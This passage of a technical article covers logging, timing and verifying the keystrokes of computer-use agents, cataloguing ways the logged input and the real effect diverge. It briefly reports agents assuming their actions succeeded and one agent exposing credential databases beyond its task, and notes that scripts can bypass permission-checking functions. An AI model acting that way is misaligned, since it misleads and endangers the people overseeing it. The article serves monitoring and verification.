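```

Each log entry contains the identifier of the script's call, a running number, the key and the time. If the script crashes, the log shows the last key the script tried to press. The developer would need similar functions for key combinations and for text. The text function can type one character at a time.

A single script can perform many actions, so OpenAI recommends checking permissions in the functions that the script uses and in the runtime, the environment where the script runs. Those functions are also a convenient place for logging. OpenAI's setup includes a "log" function, but it sends text back to the model and records only what the script passes to it, so it doesn't replace an input log.

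A script can bypass these functions, for example by importing PyAutoGUI itself or running xdotool. Replacing PyAutoGUI's keyDown function doesn't solve the problem, since its functions for typing text and pressing shortcuts don't call keyDown. OpenAI warns that limiting a script's access to Python's global variables is not a secure barrier. A log of operating-system events is a useful second record because it includes keys sent by any of these routes.

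The logger should run in the same environment as the script. OpenAI's sample client reports a timeout if it gets no result within 30 seconds, but it doesn't stop the script. A script that runs for 45 seconds therefore keeps pressing keys for 15 seconds after the timeout.

### Matching the log to frames

In an invented session, an agent has a letter open in an editor that doesn't mark unsaved changes, and has selected the date "12 May". It corrects the date, saves the letter, copies the whole text and switches to an email program. It does this in three batches, each followed by a screenshot. The harness took frame A at 0.00 seconds, B at 3.00, C at 8.80 and D at 15.00.

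| Event | Time (s) | Executed action | Window with the focus | Frames before and after | Change between the frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 2.10 | Type "14 May" | Editor | A and B | The date changes |
| 1b | 2.40 | Ctrl+S | Editor | A and B | The same change of date |
| 2a | 8.05 | Ctrl+A | Editor | B and C | The text becomes highlighted |
| 2b | 8.20 | Ctrl+C | Editor | B and C | The same highlighting |
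| 3a | 14.30 | Alt+Tab | Editor | C and D | The email program comes to the front |

The log identifies all five actions. From the frames alone, a viewer could infer only that somebody changed the date, selected the text and switched windows, and couldn't tell whether they used the keyboard or the mouse for the last two. The frames contain no sign of the save or the copy.

#### A shared clock

The harness and the desktop may run on different computers whose clocks disagree. If the desktop stamps the frames and its clock is one second behind, frame B has a time of 2.00 instead of 3.00, which puts it before the agent typed the date. Frames C and D move to 7.80 and 14.00. A reviewer who trusted these times would match every event to the wrong pair of frames, and typing a date would seem to have highlighted the whole letter.

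The harness can measure the difference by asking the desktop for the time. Let t₀ be the harness's time when it sends the question, t₁ its time when the answer arrives, and T the desktop's time in the answer. The desktop's clock is ahead by roughly

θ ≈ T − (t₀ + t₁) / 2

with an error of at most (t₁ − t₀) / 2. If the harness asks at 20.00, the desktop answers "19.02" and the answer arrives at 20.04, then θ is −1.00 seconds, give or take 0.02. Subtracting θ from each frame's time puts the frames back in the right places. In a long session the harness should repeat the measurement, because clocks drift.

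Anthropic recommends returning information such as a timestamp with each screenshot. The timestamp should record when the harness captured the screenshot, because shrinking and sending it take time.

#### Identifiers and grouping

An identifier links a request to its result even if the recorded times are wrong. Events 1a and 1b would each have their own identifier with Anthropic's toolset. They would share one with OpenAI's computer tool, so the harness also has to record each action's position in the list of actions.

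The five actions produce 30 key events in the operating system's log, counting each press and release and the Shift key for the capital M. If the logger can attach each action's identifier to its events, a reviewer can group the 14 events for "14 May". Without identifiers, the reviewer has to group the keys by time, as Desktop-Delta Bench does with letters typed within a second of each other. A pause in typing can then split one piece of text in two.

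#### Before-and-after pairs

The frame before an action is the last one captured before its first key is pressed, and the frame after it is the first one captured after its last key is released. If the program needs time to redraw, the harness should wait briefly before capturing the second frame.

Events 1a and 1b share a pair of frames, so the frames can't show which event changed the date. The harness could take an extra screenshot between the two events, which would show the new date before the agent pressed Ctrl+S. Saving that screenshot without sending it to the model would use storage but no tokens. Developers who use Claude can also limit it to one action per reply, but this makes the agent slower because it needs more exchanges with the model.

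Developers should save the frames separately from the conversation with the model, because some applications delete old screenshots from the conversation to save space. Anthropic describes keeping only the last three as a reasonable default for certain models. A log rebuilt from such a conversation would lack most of its frames.

### From keys to meanings

A log entry of "Shift+H" doesn't show whether somebody typed a capital letter or gave a command. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, describe MAP, a system that adds this kind of meaning to logs. MAP labels Ctrl+S and a click on a Save button as different inputs but can give them the same label for what they accomplish.

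MAP begins with fixed rules. It compares the keys with a list of about 400 known shortcuts, including screen-reader commands, then uses the focused element and the screen reader's state to infer what the keys were for.

| Keys | Context | Function |
|---|---|---|
| A | A text field has the focus | Type |
| Tab | Moving around the interface | Navigate |
| Enter | A button has the focus | Select |
| Shift+H | A text field has the focus | Type |
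| Shift+H | A screen reader is on, outside a text field | Navigate |
| Ctrl+S | A command to the program | Program |

Claude Sonnet 5 then adds more labels from fixed lists, such as the element that changed and the procedure the action belonged to. The model receives the log entries, including the names of the program and the focused element, but no screenshots or task description.

The researchers compared MAP's labels with human labels for 2,342 actions in 30 logs of people and agents. The table gives the average agreement per log.

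| Label | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Element that the input acted on | 81.8% |
| Resulting change | 87.3% |
| Element that changed | 77.3% |
| Procedure, such as editing or searching | 79.5% |
| Type of document or program | 86.7% |

The researchers didn't manually check the step that turns keys into functions. They report 100% for it because it follows fixed rules, so the figure doesn't show whether the rules are right. Ctrl+Y, for example, does different things in Thunderbird and Outlook, so a list of shortcuts can be wrong unless it has separate entries for each program.

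The agreement figures also don't measure how often the software did what the label describes. The human labellers could watch a video of the session for 20 of the logs, but had only the log and the text recorded with it for the other 10. In those 10, a person and a model could both read "Ctrl+S" and wrongly conclude that the program saved the file.

Agreement on procedures varied between log sources, from 93.0% for one set of agent logs to 63.4% for another. Most disagreements were about where one procedure ended and the next began. In 93.4% of the 136 errors that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues examined, MAP had divided the actions differently from the human labeller. For example, if somebody opens the "Save As" box and changes a file's format, the keystroke that opens the box could belong to opening the file or to converting it.

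MAP can't recover information that the logger didn't record. A key may move a screen reader's focus without the move being logged, and the next key's meaning may depend on that move. When the agent used a mouse and a normal view, 5.7% of its actions had no recorded effect on the interface, compared with 16.7% when a screen reader was running. Some of those actions may have had an effect that the logger missed.

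The labels can also help identify who was using the computer. The researchers trained a classifier to guess which of 16 people or two agents had produced a log. It was right 25.4% of the time using the basic input actions and 43.3% using the labels for functions and changes, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. For the two agents, it was right 83.3% of the time with those labels. This might help a reviewer tell an agent's keystrokes from a user's when the log doesn't mark a takeover. However, the test used logs of whole tasks, and a few keystrokes would contain much less evidence.

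## Where the input log and the effect differ

An input log can accurately record what the harness did and still mislead a reviewer about what happened in the software. The harness may translate the model's request unexpectedly, or the input tool may press the wrong key. The key may also go to the wrong control, or reach a program that ignores it or changes the text. Most known cases come from bug reports and test suites, so they show which errors can happen but not how often computer-use agents encounter them.

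### One request, several results

Google's older Gemini 2.5 model enters text with the "type_text_at" action. In one example, the model requests it at x = 371, y = 470 with the text "highly rated smart fridges" and sets an option, "press_enter", to true. Google's sample handler carries out the request like this:

1. It converts the coordinates, which run from 0 to 999 whatever the size of the page, into pixels. On the sample's 1440×900 page, the point is 534 pixels from the left and 423 from the top.
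2. It clicks there.
3. It presses Meta+A and Backspace to clear the box.
4. It types the text.
5. It presses Enter if "press_enter" is true.

If the model leaves out "press_enter", a harness written from the documentation presses Enter, because the option defaults to true, but the sample code treats the missing value as false and doesn't. A log entry with only the coordinates and the text can therefore mean either that the search was submitted or that the text was left in the box, depending on whether the harness follows the documentation or the sample.

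In a search, the difference adds an extra step for the agent. In a chat program where Enter sends the message, the same log entry could mean a sent message or an unsent draft. A reviewer can check whether the text is still in the box and whether the page's address has changed, as it usually does after a search. The mismatch may be rare, because the model includes the option in Google's example.

Another option, "clear_before_typing", also defaults to true. The sample never reads it and always tries to clear the box. Outside macOS, this may delete only one character, as in the failed login described earlier. A May 2026 version of Google's guide had a code comment labelling this step as the Mac version, but the comment was gone by September.

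Suppose a search box contains "smart" and the click puts the text cursor at the end of the word. The table shows the results of two requests that omit "press_enter".

| Harness | Type "fridges", with no options | Type " fridges", with "clear_before_typing" set to false |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the documentation | "fridges", then Enter | "smart fridges", then Enter |
| Google's sample on a Mac | "fridges" | " fridges" |
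| Google's sample on Windows or Linux | "smarfridges" | "smar fridges" |

If the click lands in the middle of the word, the new text goes there instead.

For the Gemini 3.x "type" action, a missing "press_enter" means false in both the documentation and the sample. But the sample still tries to clear the field before typing, although the newer action has no option for clearing. On a Mac, an agent that writes an email in two "type" requests would therefore end up with only the second part. A reviewer who joined the two logged texts would see a longer email than the recipient received.

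### Keys that the harness mistranslates

Before using their *cua-speedrun* benchmark to measure the speed of computer-use agents, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) checked that the harnesses carried out the models' actions correctly. They gave each model a short instruction, such as clicking a coloured square, then compared the model's response with the action the harness executed and the input that a test application received. If the response was correct but the execution was not, they counted a harness error.

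When the model requested F5 or Page Down, the Gemini harness typed the key's name as text. F5 normally reloads a web page, but with this harness the page would stay as it was, and the letters "F5" would appear only if a text field had focus. A log of the model's requests would still contain a correct F5 request.

The harness for Qwen3.5 released Ctrl too early when the model output a Ctrl-click. In a file manager, a Ctrl-click adds a file to the selection, while an ordinary click selects only that file. An agent that tried to select three files with Ctrl-clicks and then pressed Delete would delete only the last one.

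When the model requested several tool calls at once, the same harness silently dropped all but the first. A reviewer could discover this by comparing the requests with the executed actions, but not from the requests alone.

### Wrong characters

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the input tools without a model. They sent predefined actions to a virtual machine through PyAutoGUI and SSH, a way of running commands on another computer. They tried 94 cases, including clicks, drags, key combinations and text, five times each. The test application received the intended input in 83 cases but not in the other 11.

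| Requested input | Received input |
|---|---|
| "<" | ">" |
| Text with accented letters | The text without those letters |
| The name of a shell variable | The path stored in the variable |
| Enter on the number pad, or the Menu key | No such key |
| Caps Lock, then letters | Lowercase letters |

The researchers deliberately included unusual characters and keys, so the result doesn't mean that 12% of an agent's keystrokes go wrong. They fixed all 11 cases, so the errors aren't inherent in simulated typing.

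The shell variable is an odd case because the harness sent its typing instruction through a shell, which replaced the variable with its value before PyAutoGUI typed the text. This could happen even when the agent wasn't typing in a terminal window. An agent trying to type "Save the file in $HOME" in an email could type "Save the file in /home/agent" instead.

#### Why "<" can become ">"

To type a symbol, PyAutoGUI finds its key and decides whether to hold down Shift. Lightrun's *incorrect shift-key sequences in \_\_init\_\_.py*, a copy of a bug report, quotes the line of code that makes this decision:

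```python
return character.isupper() or character in '~!@#$%^&*()_+{}|:"<>?'
```

PyAutoGUI holds Shift to type capital letters and the 21 symbols that need Shift on a US keyboard. On a Belgian keyboard, the key for the double quotation mark types a 3 when Shift is down, so a user who asked PyAutoGUI for a quotation mark got a 3. The user reported the bug and suggested removing eight of the 21 symbols from the list of shifted characters for this keyboard.

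On some keyboards, "<" and ">" share a key, and only ">" needs Shift. PyAutoGUI lists both symbols as needing Shift, so it holds Shift for both and types ">" each time. Blay, a Stack Overflow user, asked about this swap and received this explanation, but replied that their keyboard was an ordinary QWERTY model with the two symbols on separate keys, so there may have been another cause. Blay avoided the problem by pasting the symbol from the clipboard. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the swap in their test to an incorrect key mapping in X11.

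The swap can be hard to notice in a spreadsheet. Suppose an agent wants to mark overdrawn accounts and types this formula:

```
=IF(B2<0,"overdrawn","ok")
```

If the cell receives ">" instead of "<", the formula is still valid and the spreadsheet shows no error, but an account with a balance of 50 is labeled "overdrawn". The frame normally shows only the result unless the cell is selected, but the log shows the formula the agent intended.

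In a terminal, the same error can destroy data. The command `sort < names.txt` displays the names in alphabetical order, while `sort > names.txt` empties the file and waits for input. The frame would at least show the wrong symbol, because the terminal echoes it.

#### Keyboard layouts

SikuliX, a program that automates desktop software by recognising images on the screen, has similar problems. In SikuliX's *[request] type() should support other keyboard layouts than US QWERTY*, a Mac user with the Dvorak layout told it to type "hello world" and got "d.nnr ,rpne". SikuliX had pressed the keys that produce "hello world" on a US keyboard, and the Mac interpreted them as Dvorak.

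Both texts have 11 characters, so a password field would show the expected number of dots. Shortcuts can change too. The key that types S on a US keyboard types O in Dvorak, so a tool that presses keys by position could turn Ctrl+S into Ctrl+O, which opens a file in many programs.

Another layout produced an error message, which is easier for a reviewer to spot. A contributor to SikuliX's *[2.0.x] Windows* tried to send Ctrl+S with a Ukrainian layout active. The layout has no Latin letters, and the command failed. The failure would appear in a log that includes errors, but a log of only the requests would contain an ordinary Ctrl+S.

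Sometimes only certain words are typed incorrectly. In *SIkuli typing special characters*, Bate reports that the SikuliX log contained `TYPE "O'connor"` while "Oçonnor" appeared on the screen. Bate got no answer, but a likely cause is a keyboard layout such as US International, which combines an apostrophe with the next letter if it can. This layout turns an apostrophe and a "c" into "ç" but leaves an apostrophe and a "B" separate, so a developer who tested the harness with "O'Brien" would not notice the problem.

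Even a log of key events from the operating system can be correct when the resulting text is wrong. The bug report *XTEST keyboard layout is not set properly on server startup* describes a Linux user who used xdotool to type "ä" and got "a". A program that displays key events showed that xdotool had pressed the correct modifier key before the "a". The display system seemed to treat the simulated keys as coming from a US keyboard, although its settings listed the right layout.

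### Missing characters and stuck keys

On macOS Sierra, released in 2016, SikuliX typed "tt" when a script asked for "test". According to SikuliX's *[1.1.1] macOS 10.12 Sierra*, the cause seems to be a menu of accented letters that appears when somebody holds down a key. This fits the missing letters, since "e" and "s" have accented versions and "t" doesn't. The person who reported the bug reproduced it in a short Java program, so the fault was probably not in SikuliX.

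The recommended solution was to paste the text and simulate key presses only for keys such as Enter. The reporter had already tried this and said it didn't work well. The other option was to turn off the accent menu, which required restarting the affected program.

The same report mentions that in some fields, simulated typing did not trigger the "key up" event, which web pages can use to detect the release of a key. This fault may leave the text intact. Suppose a page checks a postcode on each "key up" event and activates the Submit button once the postcode is valid. The frame would show a correct postcode and the log would show correct typing, but the button would stay grey.

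Keys that are already held down can change the effect of later keystrokes. In Arch Linux's *[xdotool] Gibberish Typing + Multiple HotKeys Executions on keyboard shortcut key assigning*, a user set up Win+Y to make xdotool type YouTube's address. Pressing it instead produced garbled text and triggered other Windows-key shortcuts, such as those for opening Firefox and locking the screen. A half-second delay before typing solved the problem, which suggests that the user was still holding the Windows key when xdotool began.

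An agent could cause the same trouble by requesting "key_down" for Ctrl and never requesting "key_up". If it then typed "sap", many programs would save the document, select everything in it and open the print window. The log entry for the text would look normal, so a reviewer would have to search earlier entries for the key that was never released.

### Keys that go to the wrong place

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks on Windows, describes an agent that was supposed to copy data from Excel into Word but failed to switch programs and pasted the data back into Excel.

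A log of such an attempt could contain the same copy, switch and paste actions as a successful one. If the copied cells were still selected, pasting would overwrite them with the same contents, and the spreadsheet would look unchanged. The clearest evidence would be the next frame, with Excel still in front. A reviewer could also open the Word document and find no data in it.

Phone agents make a simpler version of this mistake. *A3* (2025), a test of agents in Android apps, reports many cases in which an agent typed before selecting the search bar or another field. It suggests that inconsistent training data may be the cause. Some of the people who recorded the examples tapped a field before typing, while others skipped the tap if the app had already selected the field. An agent trained on both would not always tap when it needs to.

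#### Typing before a window opens

The focus can also be wrong because the harness is fast. Aggarwal and colleagues built a harness that returns a screenshot 2 to 28 milliseconds after an action, compared with the two or three seconds they report for a typical one. In one of their recordings, an agent opened the "Save As" window. The window was missing from the next screenshot but visible in the one after it, 5.8 seconds later, with no action in between.

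If an agent requests, in a single batch, the "Save As" shortcut, then a file name, then Enter, a fast harness may send the name before the window opens. The name then goes into the document, followed by a line break. The input log is the same as for a successful save. In the next frame, a reviewer might see the name in the middle of the text and the "Save As" window still open.

Arrow keys have a related problem, because their effect depends on where the cursor was. One task in OSWorld, the benchmark of Ubuntu tasks, is to insert an image at the cursor in a LibreOffice Writer document. A setup script pressed the Down key eight times to move the cursor from line 1 to line 9. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that this worked only if Writer had finished loading and the cursor started on line 1.

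The script paused for a hundredth of a second between presses. If Writer missed the first five, the cursor would stop on line 4. If Writer received all eight but the cursor started on line 3, the cursor would end on line 11. The log would show eight presses in both cases, and the mistake might not be noticed until the image appeared in the wrong place.

#### A cursor that screenshots leave out

Playwright, the browser-control library in Google's sample, hides the blinking text cursor in screenshots by default. Setting the screenshot option "caret" to "initial" keeps it, but the sample doesn't do this. An agent or reviewer who sees no cursor in these images therefore can't conclude that the field isn't focused. An outline around the active field would still be visible.

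#### Text that becomes commands

Misdirected text does the most damage on pages that use single letters as shortcuts. The W3C, a web standards body, studied this problem because it affects people who control computers by voice. Its *Understanding SC 2.1.4 Character Key Shortcuts (Level A)* explains that some speech programs turn dictated words into simulated key presses. If the focus is in the wrong place, a spoken word can become a series of commands.

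W3C's *Proposed Single Key Shortcut Alternative*, an early draft of the rule, gives an example from Gmail. A colleague says "Hey Kim", and the microphone picks it up while the main Gmail window has focus. The "y" archives the current message, the "k" moves to another conversation and the "m" mutes that one. "Hey Mike" triggers the same commands, but the mute comes before the move, so it can mute a different conversation.

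The draft lists "y" as the archive key, but Google lists "e". "Hey" contains both letters, so typing it would archive something under either list if the user has turned on single-key shortcuts.

An agent that starts a reply with "Hey Kim" without selecting the reply box could do the same. The log would contain the greeting, but the next frame would show an empty reply box or none at all, and perhaps a brief notice that a conversation was archived. On a page without such shortcuts, the same keystrokes would usually do nothing.

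In another of the W3C's examples, pressing S on a page with a long discussion moves the focus to a search bar. Suppose an agent on that page types "This is fixed" without selecting the comment box. The "s" in "This" would move the focus, and the rest of the text would go into the search bar. Text missing its beginning is a good clue that the page treated the first letters as commands.

The W3C's rule requires websites to let users turn off such shortcuts or change them to include a key like Ctrl, unless they work only when a particular control has focus. Developers can use these settings to protect an agent's accounts.

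### Keys that other software intercepts

The operating system handles some shortcuts itself, such as Alt+Tab. To test these, Aggarwal and colleagues had to record the input before it reached their test application. The harness may therefore have sent Alt+Tab even if the application's own log doesn't show it.

Browsers also reserve some shortcuts. In a terminal that runs inside a web page, Ctrl+W should delete the last word. If the harness sends the keys through the operating system, the browser will normally close the tab instead. Playwright sends keys directly to the page, so the same request would normally reach the terminal. The model's request is identical in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know which tool the harness used.

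#### Screen readers

Screen readers on Windows, such as JAWS and NVDA, have a "browse mode" in which single keys are commands for moving around a page. The W3C explains that a screen reader in this mode intercepts all key presses and passes only some of them on. If a button has focus, the page receives only Space, Enter and a few general keys such as Tab.

Screen readers usually switch modes in form fields and then pass on all keys. An agent using a screen reader, as in the accessibility study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, can therefore press the same letter twice with different effects. A log of browser events would lack the keys that the screen reader intercepted.

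#### Disabled controls

A greyed-out button doesn't respond to Enter or Space. On a web page it normally can't receive focus either, so Tab skips it. Suppose a form has a text field followed by "Save" and "Cancel", and "Save" is grey because a required date is missing. An agent that presses Tab and then Enter to save the form will move from the text field to "Cancel" and activate it.

If the date had been filled in, the same two keys would have saved the form. If both buttons close the form, the frame after the keystrokes looks the same whether or not the form was saved. The earlier frame is more useful because it shows the missing date and the grey button.

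#### Input methods

People who write Chinese on a standard keyboard usually spell words in Latin letters and choose the characters from a list. The program that provides this list, called an input method editor, sits between the keyboard and the application, so it can also intercept an agent's keystrokes.

Li and colleagues encountered this with agents that used PyAutoGUI on a computer with Chinese keyboard settings. When one agent wrote a Python program to read some files, some of the code words came out in Chinese. The editor also triggered unintended shortcuts, which led to errors in opening files. Chinese characters in code are easy to recognise in a frame, as is the list of suggestions if it is still open, but an unintended shortcut may leave no such trace.

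### Text that the software changes

Even if the right field receives the right keys, the software may change the text. Burg (2016), in *Web Automation*, reported that a test typed "pycon", the name of a Python conference, but kept getting "pylon" because the Mac's autocorrect replaced the unfamiliar word. Developers of WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, fixed this within hours by turning off autocorrect in pages under automated control.

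The fix doesn't necessarily help a harness that controls an ordinary browser window through the operating system, because WebKit may not recognise the session as automated. Correction usually happens when the user finishes a word, for example by typing a space, so a frame captured right after the "n" could show "pycon" although the page later receives "pylon".

Phone keyboards can alter text too. *Large Language Models for Mobile GUI Text Input Generation* (2024) lists 37 app screens with known bugs. In one, the Android keyboard FlorisBoard added a "0" after words that began with "auto". Another app, KISS, crashed if the user typed "a" followed by another ordinary character. An agent's log could contain an entire search phrase even though the app had crashed after the second character. Harnesses that insert text without using the on-screen keyboard would probably avoid the FlorisBoard bug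 but not the crash.

#### Suggestions

Many text fields suggest completions. Suppose an agent types "Ann" in the recipient field of an email and presses Enter. The program might accept the first suggestion, which could be Ann Lee today and Anna Schmidt next week, after the user has written to Anna more often. The input log would be the same both times. The screen capture would show the chosen name but perhaps not the address, which matters if the contact has both a work address and a private one.

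Other fields accept only values from a list. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) warns its agents about this in their prompt and tells them to click the best match when a list of suggestions appears. If an agent types "Germany" and moves on without choosing the suggestion, some apps will display the word but store no country. The log and the frame will then both misleadingly show "Germany". The error may not appear until the agent submits the form and the app rejects it.

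#### Code editors

Code editors often add indentation and brackets while somebody types, which can cause trouble for a harness that sends the finished code key by key. Suppose the model requests this text:

```python
def total(a, b):
    c = a + b
    return c
```

After the first line, the editor indents the next one by four spaces. The harness then types the four spaces from the request as well. The third line begins with the eight spaces of the second, plus another four:

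```python
def total(a, b):
        c = a + b
            return c
```

Python rejects this code because of the unexpected indentation. In some other languages, the extra spaces would have no effect.

Brackets are less predictable. When the agent types an opening bracket, the editor may add the closing one. If the agent then types its own closing bracket directly in front of the added one, many editors move the cursor past the added bracket instead of inserting another, so a short line such as `print("hi")` comes out right. But if the agent types an opening curly bracket, several lines of settings and a closing bracket on a new line, the file may end with two closing brackets. The log contains only the one the agent typed, so a reviewer who copied the logged text into a new file would find nothing wrong with it.

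Pasting the code usually avoids these additions, although some editors also reformat pasted text. The agent's logged keystrokes would then be just Ctrl+V, so the harness would have to record the pasted text separately.

### Evidence that separates the possible effects

The table lists log entries from this section with two possible effects each, and the evidence that would help a reviewer decide between them.

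| Log entry | Possible effects | Distinguishing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "type_text_at" without "press_enter" | The harness submits the text, or leaves it in the box | The contents of the box and the page's address |
| Two "type" requests in one field | The field contains both texts, or only the second | The complete text in the field |
| F5 | The page reloads, or the harness types "F5" | The executed action, or "F5" in a text field |
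| A formula with "<" | The formula contains "<", or ">" | The formula in the cell, not its result |
| A password | The field receives the password, or other characters of the same length | The result of the login and the active keyboard layout |
| "test" | The field contains "test", or "tt" | The length of the text |
| Copy, switch programs, paste | The data goes into Word, or back into Excel | The window in front and the contents of the Word document |
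| "Save As", a file name, Enter | The program saves the file, or the name goes into the document | The text of the document and the files in the folder |
| "Hey Kim" | The reply begins with a greeting, or Gmail archives and mutes conversations | The reply box and the list of conversations |
| Down, eight times | The cursor reaches line 9, or another line | The position of the next text or image |
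| Ctrl+W in a web-based terminal | The terminal deletes a word, or the browser closes the tab | The open tabs |
| Tab, Enter | The form saves, or cancels | The grey button in the earlier frame and the stored values |
| "pycon" | The page receives "pycon", or "pylon" | The text after the next space or Enter |
| "Ann", Enter | The email goes to Ann Lee, or to Anna Schmidt | The full address of the recipient |
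| "Germany" in a field with suggestions | The app stores the country, or nothing | The stored value, or an error after submission |
| Several lines of code | The file matches the request, or has extra spaces and brackets | The text of the file |

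## Checking what a keystroke did

Claude sometimes assumes that its actions succeeded, so Anthropic suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence what the screenshot shows and whether the step succeeded, and try again if it didn't.

Checking the screen after a keystroke catches many mistakes, such as a file name typed into the document instead of the "Save As" window. It doesn't work for a keystroke whose effect never appears on the screen. For those, the agent or the harness needs a read-back, a check that reads the resulting value or state from the application or system, such as opening the file that the agent tried to save.

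### A screenshot after each step

In an editor that doesn't mark unsaved changes, the next screenshot looks the same whether or not Ctrl+S worked. An agent that reports success is still assuming that the file was saved, and one that reports failure and tries again gets another screenshot that doesn't show whether the save worked.

Pressing Ctrl+S twice does no harm, but an agent that follows the instruction to try again could also email the same order to a supplier twice. This could happen if the "Message sent" notice has gone by the time of the screenshot and the inbox looks the way it did before. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing a third answer, "the screenshot does not show whether it worked", and having the agent do a read-back in that case.

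Screenshots are also fairly expensive. Developers pay for model input by the token, and Anthropic says each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. A 50-step task with one screenshot per step would use 50,000 to 90,000 tokens, and more if later requests send the screenshots again. Searching a file for a phrase with a command can use far fewer tokens, because the output can be a single digit.

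### Comparing frames more carefully

Agents can miss an effect even when it is visible. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, studied agents with a component that evaluates each action by comparing the screenshots before and after it. With GUI-Owl-32B on OSWorld, wrong evaluations from this component caused 61 of the 223 failures. In 43 of those, the component misidentified what changed on the screen.

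The researchers replaced it with a procedure that separates finding the changes from judging them:

1. A program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the regions that differ.
2. A model describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as a clock. It knows what kind of action the agent took and where, but not why.
3. The model compares the remaining changes with the intended action and gives a verdict.

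The share of correct verdicts rose from 80.4% to 87.5%. Across four models, task success rose by an average of 5.9 percentage points on OSWorld and 5.0 on a similar set of Windows tasks, while tasks took 13% to 16% longer.

If Ctrl+S changes no pixels, the program has nothing to draw a box around. According to the instructions for the final verdict, the screen occasionally stays the same after a correct click, and the model can then assume success. A model that applied this advice to Ctrl+S would be making the assumption that Anthropic warns about.

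### Read-back for each kind of keystroke

| Keystroke | What to read | What a good result proves | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | The value of the field | The field contains the text | Whether the program has stored or sent it | One query, if the program exposes the value |
| Save | The contents of the file | The new text is in the file | Whether the agent's keystroke or an automatic save put it there | Access to the file and a way to read its format |
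| Sent message | The copy in the Sent folder | The email program recorded it as sent to these recipients | Whether it arrived | A few extra steps, or access to the mailbox |
| Submitted form | The resulting record | The system stored these values | Which attempt created the record | Reopening the record, or access to the database |
| Command | The exit status and the affected files | The files are now in the intended state | What they were like before | One or two short commands |
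| Password | The name of the logged-in account | The agent is using this account | Whether the typed password or an earlier login gave access | One more page |

#### Typed text

On a web page, the harness can read a field's value directly. In many desktop programs, it can use the accessibility tree, a structured description of the window that the program provides for screen readers. The tree lists each element's role, name, value and state, such as whether a checkbox is checked.

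*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool that lets agents on a Mac check, after an action, whether a field's value has changed or a dialog box has closed. A check like this would catch "tt" typed instead of "test". It wouldn't catch an app that displays "Germany" but stores no country, because the field does contain "Germany".

Accessibility trees can be incomplete, out of date or misleading, and drawing areas and remote desktops may provide almost no information. A mismatch can therefore result from a fault in the tree. The coding agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks with the tool, compared with 41.1% without it. The gain was about 10 percentage points in programs with useful trees and 6 in the others. The tool also changes how the agent finds and presses controls, so better checking explains only part of the gain.

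#### Saved files

A save is easy to check if the agent can run commands. Suppose the agent changed the date in a letter to "14 May" and saved it in LibreOffice's format, which is a zip archive with the text in a file called content.xml. This command counts the lines that contain the new date:

```
unzip -p letter.odt content.xml | grep -c "14 May"
```

If the date appears nowhere else in the letter, any number above zero means the file contains the change. A zero is less conclusive. For example, if "14" is bold and "May" is not, the file has formatting code between them, so the search fails even though the save worked. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks whether agents completed their tasks, similarly treats a failed search for a file as weak evidence.

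The time of the last change is quicker to read, but it shows only that some program wrote to the file. It would not reveal the wrong price in the earlier contract example, where the agent saved 1,000 and then pressed Ctrl+Z, which restored 100 only on the screen.

#### Sent messages

The Sent folder shows the recipients, text and attachments, so it can also reveal a message that went to the wrong person. In Gmail, the agent should wait until the Undo period ends, because someone could still cancel the message. If the agent pressed Thunderbird's shortcut for sending later, the message will be in the Outbox instead. The agent should also check for duplicates, especially if it retried sending.

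#### Submitted forms

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, describes four levels of checking for forms and similar records:

1. Look at the screen after saving. The form should show no error or unsaved edits, and the saved values or a confirmation number should be visible.
2. Reopen the record by its identifier and read the values again.
3. Read the record in a separate browser session that can't change anything.
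4. Query the database or another direct interface to the stored data.

The lower levels need less access, but the screen may show values the browser still holds from before the save. Reopening the record makes this less likely, and using a separate session makes it less likely still.

The comparison has to be exact, because a search for "$500" also succeeds on a page that says "$5000". Where possible, the harness should also count the matching records before and after the submission, since two identical orders would each pass a check of their values.

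#### Commands

A command's exit status can indicate success even when the command didn't have the intended effect, as the examples with `rm -f` and `chmod` showed. Listing the folder reveals a file that `rm -f` failed to delete. To check the permissions of the salary file, the agent can run `stat -c %a salaries.ods`, which should print 600. On a USB stick that can't store Linux permissions, the command will normally print another number.

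#### Passwords

After a login, the account page usually shows a name or email address. This confirms which account the agent is using, but not that the typed login worked, because the browser may have been signed in already. To test a new password, somebody has to log in with it in a separate session. A failed attempt may count towards the website's lockout limit.

The harness can also check a password before submitting it, because the browser holds the real text behind the dots. The harness itself should compare that text with the intended password and return only "match" or "no match", so that the password doesn't enter another log. This would catch a character changed by the keyboard layout, but not an out-of-date password.

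### Inspecting the machine after a run

Reading the file that an agent meant to change doesn't reveal changes to other files. Chen and colleagues built SCOUT to look for such changes after the agent has finished. In one file-permissions task, the screenshots did not show which files the agent had affected. SCOUT inspected the machine and found that the agent had given every user read access to hidden databases of login credentials that were unrelated to the task.

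SCOUT works in two stages. A model reads the instruction, the first screenshot and the list of actions, and writes one checklist for completion and another for safety. It has no tools at this stage. It then has up to 20 turns to work through the checklists on the live machine, where it can run commands, operate windows and retrieve earlier screenshots.

The researchers compared SCOUT with other verifiers on AutoElicit-Bench, a set of tasks with harmless instructions in which agents may still cause harm. All the verifiers in the table used the model GPT-5.6 Terra.

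| Evidence available to the verifier | F1 for detecting unsafe runs | F1 for detecting completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 11.1% | 43.5% |
| All screenshots | 69.1% | 56.7% |
| Live machine, verifier A | 29.4% | 68.7% |
| Live machine, verifier B | 38.9% | 68.6% |
| Live machine, SCOUT | 75.4% | 74.5% |

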